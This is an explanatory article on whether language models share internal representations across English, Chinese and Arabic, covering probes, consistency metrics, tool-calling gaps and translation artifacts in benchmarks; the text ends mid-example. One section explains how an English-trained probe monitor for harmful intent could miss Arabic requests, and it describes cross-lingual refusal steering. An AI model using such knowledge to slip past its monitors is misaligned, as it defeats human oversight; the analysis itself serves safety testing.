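# Do language models represent English, Chinese and Arabic in the same way? Task behaviour, probes and shared representations

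## What it means for languages to share a representation

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Most current models do this in many languages. Suppose someone asks such a model "Where was Alan Turing born?" in English, then in Chinese (艾伦·图灵出生在哪里？) and Arabic (أين ولد آلان تورنغ؟), and it correctly answers London, 伦敦 and لندن. These answers don't show how the model reached them, and the two simplest explanations are very different.

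One possible model stores the fact once. Its early stages turn each question into the same internal request (Turing, birthplace), the request retrieves one record, and the late stages express the result in the language of the question. Another possible model stores three copies, learned separately from English, Chinese and Arabic text, and each question reaches only the copy learned from its own language. Both models would give the answers above. But if an engineer overwrites the record that the English question reaches, the first model gives the new answer in every language, while the second still answers London in Chinese and Arabic.

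Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, treat a single shared store of facts and separate copies for each language as the two ends of a range. They point out that a single store produces matching answers, but that matching answers can also arise without one. When they edited facts in one language and asked about them in another, most of their models showed high agreement among Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic but little sign of a common store behind it. Those models are small and old, so the finding is better evidence that models can agree across languages without a common store than that current systems do. A model could also fall between the two ends, with one record for famous facts and separate copies of obscure ones.

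### Tokens, layers, hidden states and features

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. Each token enters the model as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector, partly by using information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, has 16 layers, and each hidden state has 2,048 numbers.

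At the top of the stack the output layer turns the last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

p = softmax(W h)

Here h is the hidden state after a final rescaling, W is a matrix with one row for each vocabulary token, and softmax converts the resulting scores into positive numbers that add up to one. "London" and 伦敦 begin with different tokens, so the final hidden states have to differ for the model to write the right one. The starting vectors differ too, because the questions consist of different tokens. Any sharing therefore has to occur in between, which is why so much of the debate concerns the middle layers.

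A single one of those 2,048 numbers rarely means anything on its own. Researchers look instead for features: directions in the space of hidden states that correspond to some recognisable property, such as "this text is in Arabic" or "a city comes next". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network for finding them. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rewrites each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them:

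h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The constant b is the same for every input, and nearly all the weights a are zero for any given input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. A researcher can then check whether the Turing question activates the same features in each language. The dictionary depends on the text used to train it. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a close relative of the SAE on equal amounts of each language, because an unbalanced sample would bias the features towards the dominant language.

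### Why English, Chinese and Arabic

English, Chinese and Arabic belong to different language families and use different scripts, so even Turing's name is written with different characters in each. This makes them a hard case for shared representation, since Ifergan and colleagues found the most sharing among languages written in the same script.

The three languages also differ in what counts as a written word. English puts spaces between words, but Chinese does not, so a reader or a program has to find the boundaries. For example, 研究生命起源 means "study the origin of life", but its first three characters alone mean "graduate student". Arabic uses spaces, but conjunctions, some prepositions and the article attach to the following word, so وبالمدينة, "and in the city", is one written unit.

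Most Arabic words are built from a root, usually of three consonants, combined with a pattern of vowels and affixes. Ordinary text omits the short vowels, so different words can look the same. The verb in the Turing question, ولد, is *wulida* ("was born"), but the same letters also spell *walad* ("boy"), and readers can only tell which is meant from context. Arabic also has a formal written variety, Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), alongside spoken dialects that differ from it and from one another. Nearly all results reported for "Arabic" are for MSA.

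Languages also differ greatly in how much training text they have. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) reports that about 90% of the training corpus for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, was English, compared with roughly 40% of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many developers use. Few developers publish such figures, so Takase and Honda estimated them for other models by having each model generate 100,000 sequences without a prompt and counting the languages in the output. For Llama 2, the estimated ranking of languages matched the published one fairly well (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes). The widely used open models in the comparison all appeared to have been trained on a much higher proportion of English than the web contains.

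Arabic is the sixth most-spoken language in the world but accounts for only about 0.6% of pages in the first two Common Crawl releases of 2025, according to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025). The true share is probably higher. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, attributes the likely undercount to language-detection software that handles Arabic dialects and script poorly. Chinese falls between English and Arabic. FineWeb-2, a large web corpus without English, has about ten times as many documents in Mandarin (12.66%) as in Standard Arabic (1.26%), according to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model.

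The imbalance in training data complicates every comparison, because the languages also differ in script and grammar. Chinese helps a little, since it also has a non-Latin script but has far more text than Arabic. If a result holds for English and Chinese but fails for Arabic, that suggests the cause is the amount of data or Arabic word structure rather than a non-Latin script in itself, though it doesn't settle the matter.

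### Five levels of sharing

Researchers use "shared representation" for different findings. Here it means an internal state or component that carries the same content in several languages and that the model uses in the same way in each. Five claims lead up to sharing in this sense. The weakest is (a) **the same answers**, meaning that the model gives equivalent outputs to equivalent inputs. Both imaginary models above satisfy it.

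Claim (b) is that **the same information is decodable in each language**. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states, separately for each language. If every probe beats a stated baseline, the information is present in every language. But the model may hold a separate copy for each language, and it may not use the information.

Under (c), **the same geometry up to a rotation**, the hidden states of matched sentences are about the same distances apart in each language, so if two sentences are close together in English, their translations are close together in Chinese. If the rows of a matrix X are the English hidden states and the matching rows of Y are those of the Chinese translations, with each language's average subtracted, then (c) means that Y ≈ XR for some rotation R.

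Subtracting each language's average hidden state matters because a constant difference between languages can obscure what they share. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran 400,000 parliamentary sentences through Llama 3.2 1B, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In an early, a middle and the last layer, 98 or 99% of sentences were closest to their own language's average. They take this as evidence against a language-neutral middle, and it does rule out hidden states that are identical across languages. But if every French hidden state were the Spanish one plus a constant shift, the sentences could still cluster by language, as Martins and Dunn observed, even though the relations among sentences would be the same in both languages. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026), which studies a translation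 model, removes each language's average to isolate what the languages have in common.

With (d), **the same directions**, the representations must match without rotation. Imagine hidden states of only two numbers, with true statements to the right of false ones in English and above false ones in Chinese. A quarter turn would make the geometry match, but a probe trained on English would use the horizontal coordinate, which doesn't separate true from false statements in Chinese. If the directions are the same, the English probe works in Chinese unchanged. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports stable, well-aligned concept directions within language families, and cautions that some overlap between languages may come from surface features rather than shared meaning. English, Chinese and Arabic belong to different families, so good alignment among them would be stronger evidence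 of shared meaning than alignment within a family.

The strongest claim, (e) **exchangeable states**, is that a hidden state from the English run can replace the corresponding one in the Arabic run without disrupting the computation. Researchers test this by making the replacement, which is called patching. If both runs use a question about Turing, an unchanged answer is weak evidence, since the replaced state might have no effect on the output. A more informative test is to patch in the state from an English question about Marie Curie's birthplace and see whether the Arabic answer changes to وارسو (Warsaw). *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes earlier patching experiments in which researchers could change an output's language and concept independently, as one would expect if some of the state is interchangeable.

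| Level | Evidence that tests it | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Same answers | Accuracy and consistency on matched questions | Whether the model has one store or several |
| (b) Same information decodable | Probes trained separately in each language, against a baseline | Whether the information is in the same place, and whether the model uses it |
| (c) Same geometry up to a rotation | Similarity scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) on matched sentences | Whether a direction found in one language works in another |
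| (d) Same directions | Probe transfer; SAE features active in several languages; steering with a vector from another language | For probes and features, whether the model uses the direction |
| (e) Exchangeable states | Patching between languages | Whether the result holds for other layers, tasks and facts |

A model can reach one level without reaching those below it. For example, it can have the same directions in its middle layers for different languages and still answer wrongly in Arabic because of errors in earlier or later layers. Editing a fact, as Ifergan and colleagues did, tests whether languages depend on the same stored weights, not whether their hidden states are similar, so it doesn't fit neatly into any row.

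Sharing a model with another language changes how a language is represented. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares controlled models trained on English plus one other language. Even after the researchers explicitly aligned the models' representations, the positions of English concepts relative to one another depended on the second language, so English is not a fixed baseline for measuring other languages.

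### The main positions

In the concept-space view, a model's middle layers represent content in a form that isn't specific to any language, and its outer layers translate into and out of that form. In the English-intermediary view, a model converts other languages into something close to English, processes them in that form and converts the result back. In the separate-stores view, much of a model's factual knowledge is stored in language-specific copies, especially when the languages use different scripts. In the measurement view, the answer depends on the method used, so no single method can settle which language, if any, a model works in.

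The internal-English and concept-space views both predict shared representations in the middle layers, and their supporters cite some of the same experiments. *LinguaMap* (2026) counts a 2024 study by Wendler and colleagues as evidence for internal English, whereas Martins and Dunn list it among the work that favours a concept space. The two views disagree about whether the middle layers resemble English because English is a step in the computation or because the concept space was shaped by training text that was mostly English. Harrasse and colleagues trained a small model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, but no English, and its features still became more multilingual towards the middle layers. Shared representations therefore do not require English, at least in a model of that size. They are also compatible with separate stores for particular facts, because a model could process grammar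 and common concepts jointly and still retrieve a birthplace from a language-specific store.

There is direct evidence for the measurement view. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same hidden states, in tests that included Arabic and Chinese. Reading a state directly through the output layer gave much more weight to English than comparing it with each language's typical hidden states. Without a ground truth, they could not say which method was closer to the model's actual computation. However, they studied which language a state appears to be in, and a state can look English or Arabic even when its content is shared across languages.

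### What depends on the answer

Developers run most of their safety tests in English. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief on testing whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or serious cyberattacks. The Forum warns that a model's safety properties in English may not match its behaviour in other languages, and that safety training rarely takes place outside English. AILuminate, one benchmark the brief cites, covers English, Chinese and French, and the five more languages planned do not include Arabic.

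The Forum notes emerging evidence that safety performance degrades outside English, but it remains unclear whether the cause is the model, the separate classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, or both. The Forum therefore recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately.

An English safety test is informative about Arabic only if the behaviour carries over (level a). A monitor that reads hidden states with a probe for harmful intent, trained on English prompts, needs level (d), because the Arabic hidden states must vary along the same direction and by enough to cross the alarm threshold. If the two languages' representations match only up to a rotation, the monitor can miss every harmful Arabic request even when the model processes the request correctly. An edit that removes a dangerous fact needs both languages to use the single store, or the fact will survive in the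 other language.

Some evidence suggests that languages can share a direction. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes a method that extracts a "safety" vector from harmful and harmless prompts and uses it to modify a model so that it refuses more often. A vector from English prompts substantially raised refusal of harmful requests in Arabic, and a vector from Arabic prompts did the same in English, though transfer was weaker in one model, Yi-6B-Chat, particularly in Arabic. The Arabic prompts were machine translations of the English ones, so these results don't show whether the vector would work as well on requests that Arabic speakers wrote themselves.

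## Performance gaps and agreement on the same task

To find out whether a model gives the same answers in two languages, which is level (a), researchers usually put the same questions to it in both and mark the answers. Several measures can come out of those marks, and a model can look good on one and mediocre on another. Suppose a model answers 500 questions in English and in Arabic, with these invented results:

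| | Right in Arabic | Wrong in Arabic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 420 | 30 | 450 |
| Wrong in English | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 430 | 70 | 500 |

### Measuring the gap

The model's accuracy is 90% in English (450 of 500) and 86% in Arabic (430 of 500), a gap of 4 percentage points. Developers often report the Arabic score as a percentage of the English score instead, which is 86/90, or 95.6%. Both figures describe how much worse the model does in Arabic overall, but they don't show how many questions it gets right in only one language. Here there are 40 such questions. If the model had been right on 50 questions only in English and on 30 only in Arabic, there would be 80, but both figures would be the same.

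The gap might also be luck. A researcher can check with McNemar's test, which uses only the 40 questions on which the languages differ, since the other 460 favour neither. If neither language had an advantage, the 40 should split about evenly. They split 30 to 10:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

Luck alone would produce a value of at least 10 less than 0.2% of the time, so the model is very probably better in English on questions of this kind. The statistic grows with the number of questions, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap. On a 50-question test with the same proportions, the split would be 3 to 1 and the statistic only 1, which could easily be luck.

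### Measuring agreement

Consistency is whether the model answers each question the same way in both languages. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of questions that the model gets right in both languages or wrong in both. Here it is 460/500, or 92%.

That sounds high, but a model that is usually right in each language will usually agree with itself whatever is going on inside it. If success in Arabic had nothing to do with success in English, the expected agreement would be the chance of two right answers plus the chance of two wrong ones:

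0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.788

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.92 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa cannot reach 1 in this example because the model makes 20 more errors in Arabic than in English. Even if it repeated every English error in Arabic, kappa would be about 0.81.

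Another measure of agreement is the probability of a correct answer in one language given a correct answer in the other. The model is right in Arabic on 93.3% of the questions it gets right in English (420 of 450), but on only 20% of those it gets wrong in English (10 of 50). It is right in English on a slightly higher share of the questions it gets right in Arabic, 97.7% (420 of 430).

Most of the kappa of 0.62 could arise because some questions are easier than others in every language, even if the model stores its English and Arabic knowledge separately. Suppose a model has two entirely separate stores, and both contain the answers to the same 400 easy questions because text in both languages often repeats those facts. Of the 100 hard questions, the English store covers 50 and the Arabic store covers 30, independently of each other. On average, the model will answer 15 hard questions correctly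 in both languages and 35 in neither. This model also scores 90% in English and 86% in Arabic, with 90% agreement and a kappa of about 0.53.

Agreement is almost useless when scores are nearly perfect. If the model scores 99% in each language, with five errors out of 500, agreement between two languages can't fall below 98%, even if the model never misses the same question in both. Chance alone would also give about 98%, so an agreement of 98 or 99% adds almost nothing to the two accuracies. Kappa doesn't help much, because it depends entirely on how many of the five errors coincide. Kappa is 0.19 if one error coincides and 0.39 if two do, so a single badly worded question can change the conclusion, and the only real remedy is a harder test.

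### Wrong answers and RankC

Comparing only whether answers are right or wrong also ignores which wrong answer the model gave. If a model says in both English and Arabic that Turing was born in Manchester, that more strongly suggests a common source than two correct answers would, because the question has many possible wrong answers. It isn't conclusive, because a plausible mistake may be equally common in English and Arabic text.

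Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) turned this idea into a measure called RankC in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. Earlier work had divided the number of questions answered correctly in both languages by the number answered correctly in at least one (420/460, or 91.3%, in the example above). That ratio does not count consistent errors as agreement, and it tends to be low when accuracy is low. Qi and colleagues designed RankC to measure consistency independently of accuracy.

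To compute RankC, a researcher gives the model an unfinished statement, such as "Steve Jobs worked for …", and a list of N candidate answers. The model's probabilities put the candidates in order, once for each language. P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two orders have in common. The score for one question is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ P@1 + w₂ P@2 + … + w_N P@N

where w_j = e^(N−j) / (e^(N−1) + e^(N−2) + … + e⁰)

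The weights add up to 1 and fall quickly, so the top of the list matters most. With three candidates, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the English order is Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Arabic order is Microsoft, Apple, Google. The top candidates differ, so P@1 is 0. The top two are the same pair in both lists, and all three candidates are the same, so P@2 and P@3 are both 1. The score is about 0.33. If the orders differ only in second and third place, it is about 0.88. RankC is the average score over all questions.

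Qi and colleagues applied this to 6,792 statements, each translated into 17 languages, with about ten candidates per statement. Consistency was low in every model. It was lowest in BLOOM-3b, an open multilingual model with 3 billion parameters, which averaged 25% across language pairs. That is only about 9 points above the average score for two unrelated orderings of ten candidates, which is about 16%. A BLOOM model five times larger was slightly more accurate, but its average consistency was only about 2 points higher.

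Qi and colleagues concluded that facts may spread between languages mainly through shared word fragments, rather than through deeper representations independent of language. They had initially read the high-scoring pairs as evidence for shared representations. When BLOOM-3b gave the same wrong answer in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, for example, they took it to suggest that those languages share relevant knowledge. Across language pairs, however, consistency tracked vocabulary overlap more closely than it tracked how related the languages were. English, Chinese and Arabic have few word fragments in common. The models are also tiny by current standards, so their low scores are out of date.

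### Where current models stand in Arabic and Chinese

The strongest models have nearly closed the gap on general-knowledge tests. *Multilingual support*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, gives results on Global-MMLU. This test extends MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in English, to 42 languages, largely by translation. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score. Yoruba, the lowest-scoring language on the page, is included for comparison.

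| Model | Arabic | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.3% | 98.5% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 96.6% | 97.7% | 87.0% |

Arabic and Chinese scores are level in Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Arabic falls behind only in the other two models, by 1.1 points in Haiku 5.5. This is a strong result for Arabic, given how much less Arabic text there is on the web. Any disadvantage from the amount of text and the structure of Arabic words nearly disappears in the best models on this test.

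But these are the developer's own figures, reported as ratios to English without the absolute scores. A model with 99.6% could be scoring 90% in English and 89.6% in Arabic, or 60% and 59.8%, so a reader can't tell whether the test has become too easy to separate the languages. Nobody can calculate agreement or kappa from the ratio either, because it doesn't show how many individual questions the model gets right in only one language.

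The smallest differences deserve little weight. Fable 5.2's shortfall in Arabic is 0.4%, which translation errors or excluded questions could explain. For some scores, Anthropic left out as much as 1.7% of the questions because its safety classifiers blocked them or they went unanswered.

The models were tested with thinking set to maximum effort, so they could write out long reasoning before answering. A model could therefore translate every Arabic question into English first and score almost as well in Arabic as in English, even if its hidden states for the two languages had little in common.

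### Arabic requests with English tools

Much larger gaps appear when the model has to act on a request. In tool calling, a model turns the request into a structured command for another program, such as a weather service or a database. It has to choose the right command and fill in the right values.

In *Arabic Prompts with English Tools*, Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues (2026) built an Arabic version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard English test of how well models call tools. They machine-translated the user requests, the system prompts (general instructions a model receives before the conversation) and the tool descriptions, with little human review. They tested five open models: gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Llama-3.3-70b from Meta, and three versions of Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba (qwen3-30b, qwen3-4b and qwen3-4b-thinking). Llama-3.3-70b does not officially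 support Arabic.

The researchers independently varied the language of the user's request, the system prompt and the tool descriptions across 14 categories of task. Among pairs of runs that differed only in the language of the request, accuracy was higher with English in 350, higher with Arabic in 10 and equal in 32.

Those counts refer to whole test settings, not individual questions, and a setting counts as a win for English however small the difference. The average loss was between 5 and 10%, but in some settings accuracy fell from 80–90% in English to 40–60% in Arabic. The 392 comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same questions and the same five models, but the direction of the effect is still hard to doubt.

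The language of the tool descriptions mattered nearly as much. English descriptions did better in 322 comparisons and Arabic ones in 37, while the language of the system prompt made much less difference. Arabic requests combined with Arabic descriptions generally performed worst. Translating the descriptions into the user's language made performance worse, so Kubrak and colleagues infer that the models' internal logic for matching requests to tools is fundamentally English.

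The results are not enough to support this inference. Programmers almost everywhere name their commands in English, so a model's training data will contain very few commands with Arabic names. The model could represent the request "what's the weather in Cairo?" identically in English and Arabic and still handle an unfamiliar Arabic command badly.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. A call counts as correct only if its structure and values match the answer key, and Kubrak and colleagues acknowledge that this may misjudge free-form Arabic values. For example, if the key contains "Cairo" and the model fills in القاهرة, the scorer can mark a sensible call as wrong. Consistent with this, performance fell least when the models only had to decide whether a tool was relevant, and more when they had to issue several calls with many values. But it also fell fairly little on simple single calls,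 which do require values, so scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap. More complicated tasks may also be harder to carry out in Arabic.

The contrast with Global-MMLU doesn't show that the language gap is larger for tool use than for knowledge, because the five open models are much weaker than the latest Claude models and there is no published comparison here of the same models on both tests. Extra reasoning also seems to help. The model qwen3-4b-thinking, which reasons before it answers, beat the ordinary qwen3-4b in 96 of 112 settings, with clear gains on Arabic requests.

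### The values Claude expresses

Accuracy can be measured only on questions with a right answer. Many requests have none, such as whether to take a new job or how to improve a business plan. On these, a model can be equally competent in two languages and still respond differently.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* compared the values in Claude's responses in 20 languages. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found 3,307 values in conversations with Claude, counting any normative consideration that a response states or demonstrates. Anthropic grouped these into 339 broader values. It then sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, divided equally among the languages and three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7). Claude labelled each value as present or absent in each conversation.

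The researchers then used a statistical method to reduce the 339 labels to four axes, based on which values tended to occur together. The axes run from deference to caution, from warmth to rigor, from depth to brevity, and from candor (being open about uncertainty) to execution (giving a polished, confident result). The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that differences between languages would not just reflect what people talk about in each one.

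In English, Claude leaned towards caution over deference, rigor over warmth, depth over brevity and candor over execution. In Arabic, it leaned the other way on all four axes. Of all the languages, Claude showed the most deference in Arabic and the most caution in English, and its warmth in Arabic was second only to its warmth in Hindi. Warmth meant polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas, and rigor meant questioning assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence. Anthropic also reports that Claude emphasises different values in Chinese than in English, but it does not place Chinese among the languages at the extremes.

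An Arabic speaker and an English speaker could therefore get equally accurate facts from Claude but quite different impressions of whether their plan is good. The models in this study are older than those in the Global-MMLU table, but the newer models' high relative accuracy is no reason to expect that the difference has gone away.

The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation in values that remains after the controls. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report on the study, reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, also assigned the labels. If Sonnet 4.6 labels ordinary Arabic courtesy as warmth more often than its English equivalent, some of the difference will come from the labelling. Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out a remaining bias.

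The conversations also aren't matched. Arabic and English speakers wrote their own requests, and statistical controls can't make these equivalent. Real requests are better evidence of what users experience, but matched requests are needed to test directly whether behaviour is language-invariant, meaning that equivalent inputs produce equivalent outputs.

Even if the model really does express different values in Arabic, it could still understand the business plan the same way in both languages. It could reach the same judgement and then express it according to different conversational norms, or habits learned from different training text. Anthropic doesn't yet know which properties of the training data cause the variation, or how much of it is desirable.

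### What behaviour can establish

A performance gap does not prove that the languages have separate representations. The model that stores Turing's birthplace once for all languages could still answer the Arabic question incorrectly. It may interpret ولد as "boy" instead of "was born" and fail to retrieve the fact, or it may retrieve the right city but fail to write it in Arabic. A poorly translated question can cause an error even if the model processes it correctly. The extra tokens that some languages need for the same text can also cause errors.

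Equal performance across languages does not prove that a model uses shared representations either. Fable 5.2's 99.6% in Arabic and Chinese could come from one store of facts, from a separate well-learned copy for each of the three languages, or from translating into English during its reasoning.

If a fact appears only in the English part of a model's training text and the model correctly answers a question about it in Arabic, the two languages cannot be completely separate in the model. Researchers seldom know a large model's training text well enough to be sure that a fact appears in only one language, but they can train a model on invented facts in one language and test it in another. A correct Arabic answer would still not show whether the model used a representation common to both languages or first converted the question into English.

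## Translated prompts and independently written prompts

The Arabic and Chinese questions in Global-MMLU were translated from English, as were the Arabic requests in the tool-calling test. In Anthropic's study of values, users wrote their own requests in each language. This difference in origin can create or hide a gap in results between two languages, regardless of how the model represents them.

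### What each design holds fixed

Translated prompts start from one source set. Every English question has an Arabic counterpart with the same content and correct answer, so a researcher can compare the two languages question by question and calculate agreement or kappa. But translators make mistakes, and even a correct translation can read oddly. "The window was broken by the boy" may become كُسرت النافذة من قبل الولد, which copies the English construction, where an Arabic writer would more naturally write كسر الولد النافذة ("the boy broke the window"). Translation also keeps the original subject matter, so an Arabic prompt set may include questions about American law.

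Independently written prompts avoid these problems, because people write them in their own language and about their own concerns. But the questions then differ between languages. If a model scores 85% on a Chinese exam and 75% on an Arabic one, it may be worse at Arabic, or the Arabic exam may be harder or cover different subjects. Researchers also can't calculate how often the model's answers agree across the two languages, because no question appears in both.

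### Errors in a translated mathematics test

MGSM is a widely used test of 250 English school mathematics problems, with professional translations into ten languages, including Chinese but not Arabic. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the original version. Every model scored above 94% in English, and nearly all scores in the other languages were lower. GPT-5 scored 17.6 percentage points lower in French than in English, which is surprising for a language with so much training text.

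Some of the translations were wrong. One English problem asked how many girls were not in the girl scouts, but the German version asked how many were. Another translation turned "5 less than" into "5 times less than". A model that correctly solved the German problem as written would be marked wrong. But where "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", most models still solved the problem as intended. Peter and colleagues also reworded 22 of the English problems, mostly because they were ambiguous.

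The scoring program also had errors. It looked for the last number after a fixed answer word and was written for English punctuation. Two thousand can be written as 2.000 in French, which the program read as 2. It also failed to match Bengali numerals with the ordinary digits in the answer key. On the same questions and answers, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 45.2% in Bengali with the old program and 86.4% with a corrected one. Correcting the questions as well raised the score to 91.2%.

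The table shows how many percentage points each model scored below its own English result, before and after both corrections. A negative number means the model did better than in English.

| Model | French, before | French, after | Chinese, before | Chinese, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 | −0.4 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
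| DeepSeek V3 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13.2 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.6 | 2.0 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 7.6 |

GPT-5's score in French rose 10 points with the new scoring program and another 8.4 with the corrected questions. In Chinese, the new program changed no model's score, so all of the improvement came from the corrected questions.

The corrected gaps may be slightly too small because of how Peter and colleagues chose what to correct. They looked for translated problems that most of the strong models failed, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and repeated or reworded the translations until models could solve the problems. They checked that each new version kept the relevant facts, but if models had failed a sound translation because they understood the language poorly, this procedure would have replaced it with an easier one.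 The changes to the scoring program don't have this problem, and they account for more than half of GPT-5's improvement in French.

Peter and colleagues warn that MGSM is now saturated because strong models solve almost every question in every language. GPT-5's remaining gap in French is three questions. A harder test could still reveal large differences between languages. MGSM remains useful for smaller models such as Gemma 3 12B, which kept most of its Chinese gap.

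### How accurate translations change a test

A translation can be correct and still make a question harder. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) showed this with XNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The test's creators wrote the pairs in English, and professional translators then translated the two sentences of each pair separately. If both English sentences mention a doctor, one Arabic sentence might use طبيب and the other دكتور. Both translations are correct, but the Arabic sentences no longer share the same word for "doctor".

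This matters because models of that period were more likely to predict that one sentence implied the other when the two shared words. Artetxe and colleagues trained XLM-R, a multilingual model from 2019, for the task on English pairs. It labelled 32.4% of the English test pairs "implies" but only 27.0% of the translated ones, while the correct figure was a third in every language.

They then machine-translated the English training pairs into Finnish and back, which loosened the overlap in the same way, and trained XLM-R on the result. Its accuracy rose from 79.8% to 83.0% in Arabic and from 80.3% to 83.9% in Chinese, but fell from 90.4% to 89.5% in English. The gap between English and Arabic shrank from 10.6 points to 6.5, although the training data included no Arabic pairs. A mismatch between original and translated text had caused several points of the apparent weakness in Arabic.

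XLM-R is obsolete, and there is no reason to expect an effect that large in current models. The effect was smaller on tests where translators had seen a passage and its questions together. Artetxe and colleagues therefore recommended translating whole documents if a test has to start from English. Otherwise, they recommended writing originals in every language or starting from a language other than English.

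### Whose knowledge a translated test covers

Improving a test's translation can't change its subject matter. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to examine 2,850 questions from the English original, 50 from each of its 57 subjects. The annotators judged by majority vote that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, compared with 3.1% for East Asia and 2.7% for the Middle East.

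A near-equal Arabic score on Global-MMLU therefore shows that a model can use knowledge from a largely Western curriculum when asked in Arabic, but it is weak evidence of how well the model knows, for example, Jordanian law. This Western bias is partly an advantage for studying shared representation. Most text about American law is in English, so a model that answers questions about it equally well in Arabic has probably carried some knowledge across, by whatever route.

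The Arabic and Chinese versions of the test were also prepared differently. For Arabic, paid professionals corrected the output of Google Translate. For Chinese, Singh and colleagues used a professional translation that OpenAI had published. A small difference between a model's Arabic and Chinese scores could therefore be due to the translations.

Singh and colleagues recommend reporting culturally specific questions separately because the ranking of the 14 models they tested changed more on those questions. On average, 5.7 models per language changed places, compared with 3.4 on the remaining questions. The number of questions could also have contributed to this difference, since there were 792 culturally specific questions and 2,058 others, and rankings fluctuate more on a smaller set. So could the subjects, since 55.8% of the culturally specific questions came from the humanities and only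 2.9% from science, technology and mathematics.

### Exams written in the language

For Chinese, the best-known alternative to a translated exam is CMMLU, which has about 11,500 multiple-choice questions on 67 topics. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) reports a CMMLU score of 50.0% for a version of the open model Mixtral adapted to Chinese, without worked examples in the prompt. For *ArabicMMLU*, Koto, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 14,575 questions in MSA from school exams in North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf. The best Arabic-focused model they tested scored 62.3%.

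Both scores are from early 2024 and don't show how well current models perform. They also can't be used to compare performance in Chinese and Arabic, because the exams share no questions and the scores come from different models. A fair comparison would need at least the same model tested on both exams and an independent measure of their difficulty, such as local students' scores.

Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, extended tests of regional knowledge to many languages. Its successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), has more than 220,000 questions from local sources, covering 91 languages and 86 countries. Labels distinguish four kinds of question: those with the same answer everywhere, those whose answer varies by country, those about well-documented facts of a place, and those that depend on knowledge found mainly in local sources. Leading models generally did worst on the last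 kind.

That result alone doesn't distinguish facts the model never learned from facts it can retrieve in only one language. But INCLUDE-2.0 includes an English translation of every question. A model that can retrieve a fact only in Arabic should answer the Arabic original correctly and fail the English version, whereas a model that never learned the fact should fail both.

### Crossing the two designs

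A crossed design uses questions written in each language and asks all of them in both. Suppose a model gets these invented scores:

| | Asked in English | Asked in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Written in English | 90 | 82 |
| Written in Arabic | 74 | 80 |

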